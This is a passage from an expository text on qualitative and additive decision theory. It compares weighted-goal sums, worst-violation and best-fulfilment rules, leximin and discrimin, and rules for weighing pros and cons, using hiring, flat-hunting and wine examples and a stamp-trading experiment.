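- hire D +7, E +5, A +3, B +1, C +2

The second list replaces the penalty for having more than one person in a group with a reward for having anyone in it. All 26 teams have the same total under both lists, so the department's hiring decisions would not show which one it was using.

Positive weights do restrict the interactions if the form of the goals is also restricted. When every goal is an "or" of statements without "not", as in this last list apart from the single candidates, an extra person is never worth more to a larger team than to a smaller one. When every goal is an "and" of such statements, an extra person is never worth less to the larger team. Uckelman and colleagues show that the converse of each statement is false. Suppose someone values any one of three items at 1 and any two at 2, but gains nothing from adding the third.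 An extra item is never worth more to this person as the collection grows, but representing these values with "or" goals requires a weight of −1 on "at least one of the three".

The table implies that the additive rule alone can fit any assignment of utilities to teams. For each possible team, we can write a goal that describes that team completely and give the goal a weight equal to the team's utility. Exactly one goal is then true in each world, so the sum is just that goal's weight. Saying that an agent adds up its gains and losses is therefore informative only if there is some limit on what its desires may be about.

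The form of the goals also affects the length of the list. Uckelman and Endriss imagine a bidder in an auction who offers one euro for any non-empty set of items. A single goal, "at least one item", expresses this. If the bidder may use only "and" goals, every non-empty set needs its own goal, with weight +1 if the set has an odd number of items and −1 if it has an even number. With 20 items, the bidder needs 1,048,575 goals instead of one.

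### Finding the best world

Scoring one team is easy, because one only has to check each goal on the list. Finding the best team can be much harder. Uckelman and colleagues study whether any world reaches a given utility, assuming that every combination of true and false statements is possible.

The choice is simple for two kinds of list. If every goal concerns a single statement, the agent can decide each statement separately, making it true if that adds more utility than making it false. If all weights are positive and no goal contains "not", the agent should make every statement true. The department's utility rises with each hire, so without the limit of three it would hire all five candidates and reach 35.

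For nearly all the other lists they consider, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Goals about two statements are enough to make it NP-complete, for instance if "hire both" goals may have positive and negative weights. The difficulty therefore starts with interaction, because an agent whose desires concern combinations can no longer choose the parts of a world one at a time.

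A limit on the number of hires can make the best team hard to find. Suppose a firm wants a team of 30 from 100 applicants, which allows about 3 × 10^25 teams. If each applicant has one weight, the firm picks the 30 with the highest weights. Now suppose it instead gives +1 for every pair who have worked together before. Without the limit, it could hire everyone, since all the weights are positive. With the limit, it has to compare teams. A team of 30 contains 435 pairs, so it scores 435 only if all its members have worked with one another. Checking whether such a team exists is a form of a classic hard problem, finding the largest group in a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use this problem to show what penalty logic can express, with a penalty of 1 for each member left out.

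### Rankings that fit no sum

Suppose now that each desire concerns one statement, so that the desires do not interact, and that each brings a gain. Label a world by the set of desires it fulfils. The additive rule then leaves a clear mark on the ranking, because a feature that two worlds share never affects how they compare. If X and Y are sets of desires, and Z is a set that overlaps with neither, then

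X is at least as good as Y exactly when X together with Z is at least as good as Y together with Z

Adding Z raises both totals by the same amount, so it can't change which total is higher. The hiring example breaks this condition, since A beats E alongside C and D but loses to E alongside B and C.

A complete ranking can meet this condition without coming from any set of weights, so checking a person's comparisons against the condition is not enough to show that the person adds. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had conjectured that, in probability, every complete ranking that meets the condition does come from a set of weights. There the sets are events, the ranking orders them by likelihood, and the weights are the probabilities of the individual states. The mathematics is the same in both subjects. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved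 the conjecture in 1959 with a ranking over five states.

Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, give an example of the same kind that is easy to check. Five desires p, q, r, s and t have gains of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. By addition, s alone (20) ranks just above p and q together (17). An agent could instead rank p and q together above s. To keep to the condition about shared features, the agent must then make the same swap when both sides also include r, t or both. In all four cases, no other set ranks between the two being swapped, so no other comparison changes. The new ranking is complete and transitive, and shared features never affect a comparison.

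Yet it fits no weights at all. Four of its comparisons show why:

| Worse | Better | Original sums |
|---|---|---|
| q, r | p, s | 26 and 27 |
| p, t | q, s | 29 and 30 |
| p, q, s | r, t | 37 and 38 |
| s | p, q | 20 and 17 |

No choice of the five weights agrees with all four comparisons. If one did, every entry in the left-hand column would be smaller than its partner on the right, so the left-hand total would be smaller. But both columns contain p, q and s twice each and r and t once each, so their totals are equal whatever the weights are. With the original weights, the first three comparisons hold by 1 each, and the swapped one fails by 3.

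Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions that must be added, called cancellation conditions. Each forbids any list of comparisons like the one above, in which every item appears equally often in both columns, yet each set on the left is at most as good as its partner and at least one is worse. There is one condition for each length of list, and a ranking of this kind comes from a sum exactly when it satisfies all of them. Edelman and colleagues note that the rule about shared features already excludes such lists of two or three comparisons, so a ranking that follows the rule can fail only on lists of four or more. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) requires preferences among options with several parts to satisfy a similar condition if an option's value is to be the sum of its parts' values.

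The swapped ranking isn't necessarily unreasonable. If four people shared it and each held one of the sets on the left, they could pool their things and divide them into the sets on the right. All four would be better off, although nobody had added anything. That would be normal if some of the things were more useful together, as a printer and paper are. The rule about shared features was meant to exclude such interactions, but it evidently doesn't exclude all of them. The case for the cancellation conditions is therefore only as strong as the case for treating the desires as separate.

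The gap does not matter for short lists. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that with four desires or fewer, every ranking that respects shared features and puts each non-empty set above the empty one comes from a sum. The flat-hunter has few enough desires to check for additivity by looking at shared features alone. With five desires, there is always a set of weights that never contradicts the ranking, although it may produce ties where the agent has a preference. In the swapped example, weights of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 do this, and all four comparisons in the table come out equal. With six desires, there may be no such weights.

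### How much the exact numbers matter

Under the additive rule, small errors in the estimated strengths of desires can change the choice. The flat-hunter switches from A to B once the loss for noise passes 6, the sum of the estimated losses for the long commute and the missing garden. If the flat-hunter knows only that each of those two losses is between 2 and 4, the threshold could be anywhere from 4 to 8. The flat-hunter then can't tell which flat to choose if the loss for noise is 5, even if that figure is right.

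The department's decision is no more secure. A, C and D lead by a single point, and changing any one of six of the nine weights by more than 1 in the wrong direction alters the result. If E's merit rises above 9, or A's falls below 5, the department should hire C, D and E. If B's merit rises above 5, or C's falls below 1, it should hire A, B and D. The result also changes if either of the two penalties for overlap drops below 2. Lang's slides illustrate this by accident, since leaving out the −3 was enough to put a different team first.

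Ranking the candidates by merit is not enough, because the choice of team also depends on how much a point of merit counts against leaving a course without a teacher. Suppose the panel keeps its order (D, E, A, B, C) and the proportions between the five merit scores, but multiplies them all by 1.5, to 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3. The weights for teaching and overlap stay the same. A, D and E now score 39, while A, C and D score 38, so the department would hire A, D and E and have nobody to teach logic. Any increase of more than one third has this effect.

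A department that finds this result absurd may have set its weights wrong, or it may be unwilling to trade the logic course for merit at all. If the weights are wrong, a larger weight on "hire B or C" fixes the problem, but someone has to decide how large, and a sufficiently gifted group of applicants could still outweigh it. If the course has to run, the department should take the requirement out of the sum and consider only teams that can teach it. All these comparisons concern teams whose members and merits are known. Adding up utilities across the possible results of a gamble takes further assumptions.

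Even with the right strengths, an additive agent can go wrong by counting the same desire twice, which is an easy mistake for someone writing down the desires. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues let a statement appear more than once on a list, and violating it then incurs the sum of its penalties. If the flat-hunter lists "a quiet flat" at 5 and "no traffic noise" at 5, and road noise is flat A's only problem, A's loss doubles to 10 and the flat-hunter chooses B instead. An agent that looked only at the largest loss would be unaffected, because that loss is 5 either way.

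## Ranked requirements: judging by the worst violation

The worst-violation rule avoids much of the trouble with exact numbers because it never adds anything. It gives each world w the value

v(w) = the largest loss among the desires that w violates

with 0 for a world that violates none, and the agent takes a world where this value is lowest. The rule has a mirror image that looks only at gains:

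u(w) = the largest gain among the desires that w fulfils

Here the agent takes a world where the value is highest. This is the best-fulfilment rule.

With the department's nine hiring weights, the best-fulfilment rule gives every team that includes D a score of 10, because no goal weighs more than "hire D". Eleven of the 26 possible teams therefore tie for first place. They include the team of A, C and D, which is best by addition, but also D alone, which leaves two posts empty.

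Uckelman and Endriss (2008), in *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, study this rule and call a goal superfluous if removing it would not change the utility of any world. Five of the department's nine goals are superfluous. The −3 for hiring both D and E never counts, since any team with both also fulfils "hire D" at +10. The −3 for hiring both A and B is superfluous for the same reason. So are the separate goals for A, B and C, because "hire A or C" and "hire B or C" always bring at least as much.

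In the flat example, with strengths of 5, 3, 3 and 2, each rule ties worlds that the other separates. The worst-violation rule ties all eight noisy worlds at 5 and sorts the quiet ones into three grades, while the best-fulfilment rule ties all eight quiet worlds at 5 and sorts the noisy ones into three grades.

Uckelman and Endriss point out that the two rules can favour different options. If each desire has a single strength, which serves as both its gain and its loss, the rules can't rank two options in opposite orders. Suppose the worst-violation rule strictly prefers X to Y. Then X must fulfil every desire of the highest strength, so Y can at best tie with X under the best-fulfilment rule. A reversal requires desires with different polarities. Suppose a garden brings a gain of 5 and its absence a loss of 1, while quiet brings a gain of 1 and noise a loss of 5. The best-fulfilment rule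 then prefers a noisy flat with a garden, whose largest gain is 5 against 1, while the worst-violation rule prefers a quiet flat without a garden, whose largest loss is 1 against 5.

### Only the order of strengths matters

Both rules pick one number from a list and compare it with another, so they use only the order of the strengths. The flat-hunter still has to compare the desires, but does not have to say how many parking spaces a quiet night is worth.

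The worst-violation rule ignores any improvement that leaves the worst violation unchanged, so flats B and C tie even though B has a parking space. Lang describes the Pareto ordering, which ranks one world above another only if it fulfils all the same desires and at least one more. The worst-violation rule never reverses this ordering, but it often turns a Pareto improvement into a tie. An agent that settles ties by tossing a coin could end up in flat C, paying the same rent as for B but without the parking space.

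### Which utility functions a maximum can produce

Uckelman and Endriss ask which utility functions an agent can have under the best-fulfilment rule if its goals must take a certain form, a question others had already asked about sums. A world that fulfils no goal has no largest gain, so they suggest adding a goal that is always true, with weight 0. The other weights may be positive or negative.

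| Kind of goal | Utility functions under a maximum | Under a sum |
|---|---|---|
| single statements | a set of things is worth as much as the best thing in it | each thing adds a fixed amount |
| "and" of statements, without "not" | exactly the monotone ones | all |
| "and" of statements and their negations | all | all |

The first row describes someone who can use only one thing from a set, such as a traveller with tickets for three trains that leave at the same time. Auction theorists call this unit demand. The second row matches a common way of bidding, in which a bidder names prices for several bundles and the auctioneer may accept only one.

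Under the best-fulfilment rule, a goal with "or" can always be split. "Hire A or C" at +6 has the same effect as "hire A" at +6 and "hire C" at +6, since a team with both still scores 6. Under a sum, the split also needs a penalty for hiring both. Similarly, under the worst-violation rule, a demand with "and" can always be split into separate demands of the same strength, because the largest loss is the same whether a world violates one of them or both. So the flat-hunter can list "a garden and a short commute" as one desire or two without changing the result, whereas an additive agent would give the two lists different totals for a flat with neither.

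Functions that are easy to express as a sum can be hard to express as a maximum. Suppose that quiet is worth 5, a short commute 3 and a garden 3, so a flat with all three is worth 11. Under a maximum, some goal with weight 11 must be true of that flat. If this goal required only two features, say quiet and a garden, a flat with just those two would also be worth 11, when it should be worth 8. The agent therefore needs a goal that mentions all three features. In general, goals that can mention only a limited number of features can't reproduce a sum over more features than that. Uckelman (2009), in *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, finds that nearly all of these languages can express either everything or very little.

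The same difficulty can lengthen the list of goals. Under a maximum, each utility value has to be the weight of some goal, so the list needs at least as many goals as there are different values. If 20 items are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a collection is worth the sum of its items, there are 1,048,576 different values. An additive agent needs 20 goals to represent them, and a best-fulfilment agent needs over a million. The maximum needs fewer goals for the bidder who offers one euro for any non-empty set drawn from 20 items. Under a maximum, 20 goals of one item each are enough, while an additive bidder limited to "and" goals needs 1,048,575. Uckelman and Endriss conclude that neither rule is more compact in general, and that the choice should depend on the preferences people are likely to have.

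The most utility a best-fulfilment agent can reach is very easy to find, because it is the largest weight on the agent's list. When weights are summed instead, the corresponding problem is NP-complete for nearly every kind of list. Uckelman and Endriss qualify the easy result in two ways. First, it assumes that every goal can be fulfilled. Otherwise the agent would have to check the goals one by one, which is itself a hard problem. Second, knowing that a goal can be fulfilled does not always show how to fulfil it. If the goal is a long, tangled formula, finding a world that makes it true may take a very long search. Neither problem arises when each goal is a plain "and" or a plain "or" of simple statements.

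The search is harder under the worst-violation rule. To keep every loss at or below 3, an agent must find a world that fulfils all its desires stronger than 3. Each may be easy to fulfil separately, but checking whether they can all be fulfilled together is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Limits on the available options make the search harder under any rule. Lang proves that even with a single goal, checking that no available option beats a given one is hard in general if a complicated formula specifies the available options.

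### Maximum and minimum in possibility theory

Possibility theory grades how possible or how desirable things are and combines the grades by taking minima and maxima. In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade use it to apply the best-fulfilment rule, so a world is as desirable as the strongest desire it fulfils. Any ordered scale works, including one with only a few grades, such as "not at all", "moderately" and "strongly".

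Dubois and colleagues extend desirability from worlds to statements by taking a minimum. They assume that an agent desires a statement as much as it desires the worst world in which the statement is true. In their example, Peter wants to go to the cinema and to spend the evening with a friend. If he wants the first strongly and the second moderately, an evening at the cinema is strongly desirable with or without the friend, an evening elsewhere with the friend is moderately desirable, and an evening with neither is not desirable at all. Peter then desires "the cinema or the friend" only moderately, because it could be true through the friend alone. He desires "the cinema and the friend" strongly, because it is true only if he goes to the cinema.

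In general, the desire for both things together must be at least as strong as the stronger of the two separate desires. It can be stronger if Peter also has a specific desire to go to the cinema with his friend. Without that desire, the friend's company adds nothing to an evening at the cinema, just as parking added nothing to flat B.

The theory also assumes that at least one world is not desirable at all, which prevents an agent from desiring both a statement and its opposite. Suppose Peter now wants to avoid the cinema more than he wants anything else. If he kept his old desires, every possible evening would be at least strongly desirable, since each one either includes the cinema or avoids it, and this would break the assumption. Dubois and colleagues resolve this by removing every desire up to that level. Peter rightly loses the desire for the cinema, but the drowning effect occurs here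 too, and he also loses the weaker desire to see his friend, which had nothing to do with the conflict. That desire would have survived if it had been stronger than his desire for the cinema.

Dubois and colleagues distinguish desires, which are about what the agent would enjoy, from goals, which are desires the agent has committed itself to. Someone who would enjoy both coffee and tea is satisfied with either. Someone with two goals has to achieve both, so they say that revising goals is much like revising beliefs. In possibility theory, beliefs follow the worst-violation rule. A world is judged by the strongest belief it violates, and the stronger that belief, the less plausible the world. So the worst-violation rule suits a list of requirements, while the best-fulfilment rule suits a list of pleasures.

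### When no team meets every requirement

Since only the order of strengths matters, an agent can drop the numbers and sort its requirements into levels, with the most important at level 1. Coste-Marquis and colleagues define three rules for ranking worlds by these levels. The simplest, best-out, finds the most important level at which each world violates a requirement, and ranks a world higher the less important that level is. This is the worst-violation rule with levels in place of losses.

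Lang first applies best-out to a department that can hire three people. Level 1 contains the two teaching needs (B or C, and A or C) and the two bans on overlap (not both A and B, and not both D and E). Level 2 requires D and A, level 3 requires E, and level 4 requires B and C. The team of A, B and C fails at level 1 because A and B overlap. The team of A, C and D first fails at level 3 because it lacks E. No other team satisfies levels 1 and 2, since level 2 requires A and D, the bans then exclude B and E, and only C is left to teach logic. Best-out therefore selects only the team of A, C and D, which is also the best team by addition.

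The rule does much worse on Lang's second list, for a department that can hire at most two people:

- Level 1: B or C; A or C; A or B; D or E
- Level 2: D
- Level 3: A; E
- Level 4: B; C

Meeting the first three requirements takes two people from A, B and C, and the fourth requires another person. No pair can meet all four, so best-out ranks all ten pairs equally. It gives hiring one person or nobody the same rank, since these options also violate level 1. The department gets no guidance, even though some pairs meet three of the four top requirements and others meet only one.

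Discrimin, the second rule, compares the sets of requirements that two worlds meet, going down the levels until the sets differ. If one world meets everything the other meets at that level and more, it is better. If each meets a requirement that the other misses, the two are incomparable. For example, the pair A and D is better than the pair A and E, because both miss only "B or C" at level 1 and only the first meets level 2. But A and D is incomparable to A and C, because the first pair misses "B or C" and the second misses "D or E". Discrimin settles 11 of the 45 comparisons between pairs and leaves five pairs unbeaten: A and B, A and C, A and D, B and D, and C and D.

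Leximin, the third rule, ranks worlds by how many level 1 requirements they meet. Only if two worlds tie does it compare how many level 2 requirements they meet, and so on down the levels.

| Pair | Missed at level 1 | Met at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | B or C | 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| B, D | A or C | 3, 1, 0, 1 |
| C, D | A or B | 3, 1, 0, 1 |
| A, E | B or C | 3, 0, 2, 0 |
| A, B | D or E | 3, 0, 1, 1 |
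| A, C | D or E | 3, 0, 1, 1 |
| B, E | A or C | 3, 0, 1, 1 |
| C, E | A or B | 3, 0, 1, 1 |
| B, C | D or E | 3, 0, 0, 2 |
| D, E | all but D or E | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The pair A and D ranks first. Nine pairs meet three requirements at level 1. Three of those nine include D, and of those three, only A and D meets any requirement at level 3. Every pair can be compared with every other under this rule, although some tie.

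Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that discrimin keeps every strict preference between worlds that best-out produces and adds more, and that leximin extends discrimin in the same way. If all requirements are at the same level, discrimin becomes the Pareto ordering and leximin ranks worlds by the number of requirements met.

A weakness of counting, which best-out does not share, is that the result depends on how the department words its requirements. The first three requirements at level 1 are together equivalent to "two of A, B and C". If the department writes them as this single requirement, level 1 has two requirements and every pair meets exactly one of them. D and E then rise from last place to a tie for first with A and D, at 1, 1, 1, 0 each. The department's needs have not changed, but a pair without two of A, B and C can lose up to three points under the first wording and loses only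 one under the second. Anyone who uses leximin therefore has to decide what counts as one requirement, much as an additive agent has to decide how large each loss is.

All three rules make it easy to compare two given teams, but it is harder to answer questions about the best teams, such as whether any of them includes A. Lang cites results showing that this kind of question is hard under leximin and, by the usual assumptions of complexity theory, harder still under the Pareto ordering. With leximin, one can first work out the best possible counts and then look for a team that has those counts and includes A. The Pareto ordering has no single best score, so one has to show that no other team beats a team that includes A.

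### Leximin as a sum with steep weights

Leximin gives the same rankings as the additive rule with certain weights. Suppose the flat-hunter puts quiet at level 1, the short commute and the garden at level 2, and parking at level 3, with losses of 125, 25 and 5 for each violation at these levels. Flat A loses 125, flat B loses 25 + 25 = 50, and flat C loses 25 + 25 + 5 = 55. The additive rule ranks B first, C second and A last. Leximin gives the same order because only A violates level 1, and B and C differ only in parking, which C lacks.

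These weights work because each loss is larger than all the losses below it combined: 25 is more than 5, and 125 is more than 25 + 25 + 5 = 55. In general, suppose there are n_k requirements at level k, each with loss L_k, and that

L_k > the sum of n_j × L_j over all less important levels j

Suppose leximin ranks one world above another, and let k be the first level at which they violate different numbers of requirements. The better world violates at least one fewer requirement at level k, so its loss there is smaller by at least L_k. Even if it violates every requirement at the lower levels and the other world violates none, its loss at those levels is larger by less than L_k. Its total loss is therefore smaller. If two worlds violate the same number of requirements at every level, their totals are equal. The sum therefore reproduces the whole leximin ranking, including its ties.

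Weights less steep than 125, 25 and 5 can also produce the leximin ranking. The flat-hunter's original losses do so once the loss for noise rises above 8. For the department with two posts, gains of 18, 9, 3 and 1 for meeting a requirement at levels 1 to 4 are enough. The pair A and D then totals 3 × 18 + 9 + 3 = 66, B and D total 64, and D and E total 30.

Leximin therefore differs from the general additive rule only in the weights it permits, which must be equal within a level and differ steeply enough between levels. The worst-violation rule cannot be written as this kind of sum. An additive flat-hunter prefers B to C by exactly the loss for lacking parking, however small, while a worst-violation flat-hunter is indifferent between them.

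Steep weights also explain why discrimin leaves some pairs incomparable. Suppose each loss must exceed the total of all losses at less important levels, but losses within a level can differ. Discrimin ranks one world above another exactly when every such set of weights does. A and C beat A and D if "B or C" outweighs "D or E" by more than the loss at level 2 from lacking D. If the two carry equal weight, A and D win. The department put both at level 1 without saying how much each matters, so discrimin ranks neither world above the other, whereas leximin treats the two requirements as equally important.

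People who work with sums often use steep weights to rule something out. Uckelman and Endriss do this when they translate auction bids into weighted goals. Because the auctioneer cannot sell one item twice, Uckelman and Endriss attach a penalty of "excessively large value" to any world that fulfils two bids for the same item. Adding desires to the list may require new weights, which someone who applies leximin directly does not need.

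### Refusing to compensate

Uckelman describes goals at different levels as not fungible under leximin, so no number of goals met at level 2 makes up for missing one at level 1.

This can lead to choices that few people would defend. Suppose D and E are a couple who will accept jobs only together, and A is the only other candidate left. Hiring the couple meets one requirement at level 1, while hiring A alone meets two. Under leximin, the department must therefore hire A, leave the second post empty and turn away D, the only candidate it wanted enough to give a level of their own. The problem gets worse as the list grows. A flat-hunter who puts quiet at level 1 must prefer a quiet flat with no other advantages to a noisy flat with a hundred.

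That is the right answer for a true requirement. Someone who cannot sleep in a noisy flat gets little benefit from the garden or the short commute, however many other advantages the flat has. One way to check whether a desire is a requirement is to imagine adding lower-level advantages to the noisy flat one by one. If the flat-hunter would eventually take it, quiet is a strong desire that enough other advantages can outweigh, and a sum with a large loss for noise describes the preference better. Softer rules that penalise large losses more than proportionally may also suit such a person. Few desires would probably pass this test if the list of advantages were long enough, so an agent should put very few at level 1.

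Excluding every option that violates such a strict requirement works as long as some option satisfies it. The department with two posts would have nothing left to choose from if it excluded every team that violated a level 1 requirement. Infinite penalties and best-out would both tie all the teams. Leximin still finds the teams that come closest to meeting the top requirements and uses the lower levels to choose among them. This is its main advantage over excluding options, and it matters most to people who have set more requirements than they can meet.

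The argument for levels also assumes that a requirement is either met or violated, but noise comes in degrees. If the flat-hunter ranked flats first by their exact noise level, a difference of a hundredth of a decibel would outweigh the garden, the commute and the parking combined. No finite weight per decibel could reproduce this ranking, because some differences in noise would always be too small to outweigh a garden. Someone who puts quiet first should therefore set a limit, such as a maximum number of decibels at night, and give any further reduction in noise a lower priority.

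Another way to allow for degrees is to give a requirement fallbacks. Lang describes a notation by Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre in which the department can ask for both B and C or, failing that, at least one of them. A team gets grade 1 on such a wish if it meets the first choice, grade 2 if it meets only the second, and so on, with one grade lower still if it meets none. Lang compares two pairs on six wishes:

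| Wish | A, E | A, B |
|---|---|---|
| B and C, otherwise B or C | 3 | 2 |
| A and C, otherwise A or C | 2 | 2 |
| not both D and E | 1 | 1 |
| not both A and B | 1 | 2 |
| D, otherwise A, then E, then B, then C | 2 | 2 |
| fill both posts | 1 | 1 |

A and E meet three first choices and A and B meet two, so a department that counts first choices before anything else prefers A and E. If it looked at the worst grade first, it would prefer A and B, whose worst grade is 2. A and E get a 3 because neither can teach logic.

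## Wine with dinner: when gains and losses count differently

Someone wants wine when dining out but doesn't care about it at home. Half the restaurants in town serve wine, and this person can't tell in advance which ones do. If the desire brings only a gain, a dinner out is worth 2 with wine and 0 without, for an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = +1. Staying at home is worth 0, so this person goes out. If the desire brings only a loss, a dinner out is worth 0 with wine and −2 without. The average is then ½ × 0 − ½ × 2 = −1, so this person stays at home.

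Both people want the same thing under the same condition, and for both, dinner with wine is better by 2 than dinner without it. They would agree about which restaurant to choose and how much extra to pay for one that is sure to have wine, and disagree only about whether to go out.

As with the flats, the polarity of an unconditional desire cannot cause such a disagreement under the additive rule while the list of desires is fixed. Changing it shifts every world by the same amount, whereas changing the polarity of a conditional desire shifts only the worlds where the condition holds. For the wine drinker,

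g·[out with wine] − l·[out without wine] = g·[out] − (g + l)·[out without wine]

where a bracket again equals 1 if true and 0 if false. The right-hand side describes someone whose desire for wine brings only a loss, of size g + l, but who also gets g from dining out as such. A gain on a conditional desire therefore works like a liking for the condition. By the same reasoning, a loss works like a dislike of it.

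If p is the probability that the restaurant has wine, dining out is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l, which is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l). Someone whose gain and loss are equal goes out if wine is more likely than not, while someone whose loss is twice the gain goes out only if the probability is above two thirds. The polarity parameter in van der Torre and Weydert's *Parameters for Utilitarian Desires in a Qualitative Decision Theory* controls this relation between loss and gain.

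Whether a desire should bring gains, losses or both depends on the desire. A town wants its fire brigade to put out any fires quickly. If every fire put out counted as a gain, the town would have a reason to want more fires, so this desire should bring only losses. The right choice is less clear for the desire to keep one's promises. If keeping a promise counts as a gain, people have a reason to promise things they would do anyway. If breaking a promise counts as a loss and keeping one counts for nothing, it is safest never to promise anything, and people need some other reason to make promises.

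### A separate gain and loss for each desire

In the model of Diaye and Schoch, a conditional desire can be positive, negative or both. In the wine example there are three relevant worlds, and their ranking reveals the kind of desire, provided the person has no other reason to go out or stay in:

| Ranking | Kind of desire |
|---|---|
| out with wine is best; home and out without wine tie | positive |
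| out with wine and home tie; out without wine is worst | negative |
| out with wine is best, then home, then out without wine | both |

The proviso matters because, by the equation above, a person who gains 2 from wine has the same utility in all three worlds as one who loses 2 without wine and gains 2 from dining out. If the desire to dine out is also on the list, the same utilities can be divided between the two desires in many ways. Diaye and Schoch's uniqueness result rules this out, so their assumption of logical independence must exclude lists that contain both desires.

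*Preferences as Desire Fulfilment* (Diaye and Schoch, 2003), an earlier version, states the assumption as a ban on desires that supervene on each other. One desire supervenes on another if its status cannot change unless the other's does. The desire to dine out supervenes on the desire for wine, because anyone who knows whether the desire for wine is fulfilled, violated or inapplicable also knows whether the person is dining out.

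This assumption still lets a preference reverse with circumstances. Someone who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish may prefer red at one dinner and white at the next. Such a reversal is impossible in standard models that give each attribute its own fixed value, but Diaye and Schoch allow it. They also conclude that if the sizes of utility differences are meaningful, the strengths of the desires lie on a common ratio scale. As with weight, the unit can change but the zero is fixed, so it makes sense to call one desire twice as strong as another.

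Because each desire has its own gain and loss, the model can represent loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Under the additive rule, loss aversion is often invisible. Only the combined size of the gain and loss matters for unconditional desires. If every loss is twice the corresponding gain g, that size is g + 2g = 3g, which is proportional to g, so the ranking of the desires doesn't change. If only some desires have the larger losses, those desires look stronger. Loss aversion is easier to recognise in conditional desires, because the agent avoids situations in which they would apply unless they are likely enough to be fulfilled.

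### Weighing pros against cons

Polarity can matter even for unconditional desires when the rule is not additive. Lang's general form combines the gains and the losses separately before joining the two results, and some ways of joining them give one side priority. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, describe an approach in which losses first narrow the options to the most tolerable ones and gains then decide among those, so no gain can make up for a loss. Bonnefon and Fargier describe another, by Benferhat and Kaci, which starts with the largest gain. If that gain is high, the rule then ignores it and the losses decide. If it is low, the rule treats it as one more loss, so an option can rank lower because it has nothing good about it.

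Dubois and colleagues want rules for people who can sort pros and cons into levels of importance but cannot put numbers on them. In their framework, the presence of a feature is good or bad, and its absence is neutral. A feature with a good and a bad side, such as eating chocolate, appears twice, once as a pro and once as a con. Pros and cons share one scale of importance, so a more important pro can outweigh a less important con.

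In their main example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has beautiful landscapes (a strong pro), but it is very expensive and the airline has a terrible reputation (two strong cons). The second is in an undemocratic region (a strong con), but it offers tennis, a disco and a pool (three weak pros). The table applies six of their rules to this choice, along with plain tallying, a common rule in psychology.

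| Rule | What it compares | Luc's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | the strongest pro and the strongest con, separately | first |
| bipolar possibility | the strongest arguments, with a con of one option counting as a pro of the other | tie |
| implicative | whether each option has a pro, and whether it has a con, at the highest level involved | first |
| discri | the same as bipolar possibility, after removing arguments that both options share | tie |
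| tallying | number of pros minus number of cons, whatever their importance | second |
| bivariate levelwise tallying | number of pros and number of cons, separately, from the top level down | incomparable |
| levelwise tallying | pros minus cons at each level, from the top level down | second |

In levelwise tallying, Luc first compares the holidays at the top level, where the first has one pro and two cons, for a score of −1, and the second has no pros and one con, also −1. Because the scores tie, he moves to the next level, where the second holiday scores 3 and the first scores 0. The bivariate version stops at the top level because the first holiday has more pros there and the second has fewer cons.

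The Pareto rule does badly in two other cases. Lucy can spend the summer at home or at her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, whose only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. Most people would go, but the Pareto rule cannot compare the two options because the estate has the stronger pro and home has the weaker con. Luka is choosing between two equally expensive gyms. One also has a squash court he might never use and an inconvenient location, and the location matters more to him than the court. The Pareto rule still picks the gym with the court. The location doesn't affect the result because the price is the strongest con at both gyms, but the court does because neither gym has a stronger pro.

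Under the bipolar possibility rule, Lucy chooses the Riviera, but the rule has a different fault. An option with a strong pro and a strong con ties with every other option, if no argument is stronger than these. Luc's first holiday would tie with a holiday that had beautiful landscapes and no drawbacks, and also with one that had a terrible airline and no attractions. Two options can therefore tie with a third without tying with each other. The drowning effect also returns, because Luka's two gyms tie on their shared price, however else they differ.

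Dubois and colleagues prove that levelwise tallying is the only rule that keeps all the strict preferences of the bipolar possibility rule, ranks all options completely and transitively, is unaffected by arguments that both options share, and leaves the comparison of single arguments unchanged. Like leximin, it is equivalent to a sum with steep weights. For Luc, weights of 4 for a strong argument and 1 for a weak one are steep enough, and give the first holiday a score of 4 − 8 = −4 and the second 3 − 4 = −1.

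Levelwise tallying is a special case of cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 account of choice, which subtracts a measure of an option's negative side from a measure of its positive side. The two measures can differ, so the theory allows loss aversion, which levelwise tallying excludes because a pro and a con at the same level cancel exactly.

### Trading stamps

Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, tested which of these rules people follow. They compared the seven rules in the table plus an eighth, a version of the implicative rule that first removes shared arguments. Sixty-two adults, half of them women, with a mean age of 24, each made choices about trading stamps from an invented country. Four of the stamps were rare and treasured by collectors, and four were common. Receiving a rare stamp was a strong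 pro and giving one away was a strong con, while common stamps were weak pros and cons.

The researchers chose 33 pairs of options for which the rules often gave different results. Participants could pick either option, say that they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say that they could not decide and would not accept a random choice. The last two answers let the researchers distinguish a tie from incomparability.

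Levelwise tallying correctly predicted 77% of the answers. It was the most accurate rule for each of the 62 participants, and its bivariate version was always second. The rules that use only the most important arguments failed on very simple choices. They predict indifference between a rare stamp alone and the same rare stamp with a common one, but everyone preferred to have both. Plain tallying failed because it doesn't account for importance. It predicts that people will give up two rare stamps for four common ones rather than give up one rare stamp for nothing, but 86% of participants chose to give up only one.

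Some of the other choices are less tidy (all figures are percentages of answers):

| First option | Second option | First | Second | Indifferent | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get a rare stamp for four common ones | no trade | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| get a rare stamp for another rare one | no trade | 3 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| get a rare and a common stamp for a rare one | no trade | 73 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
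| give away a common stamp | get a rare stamp for another rare one | 45 | 38 | 3 | 14 |
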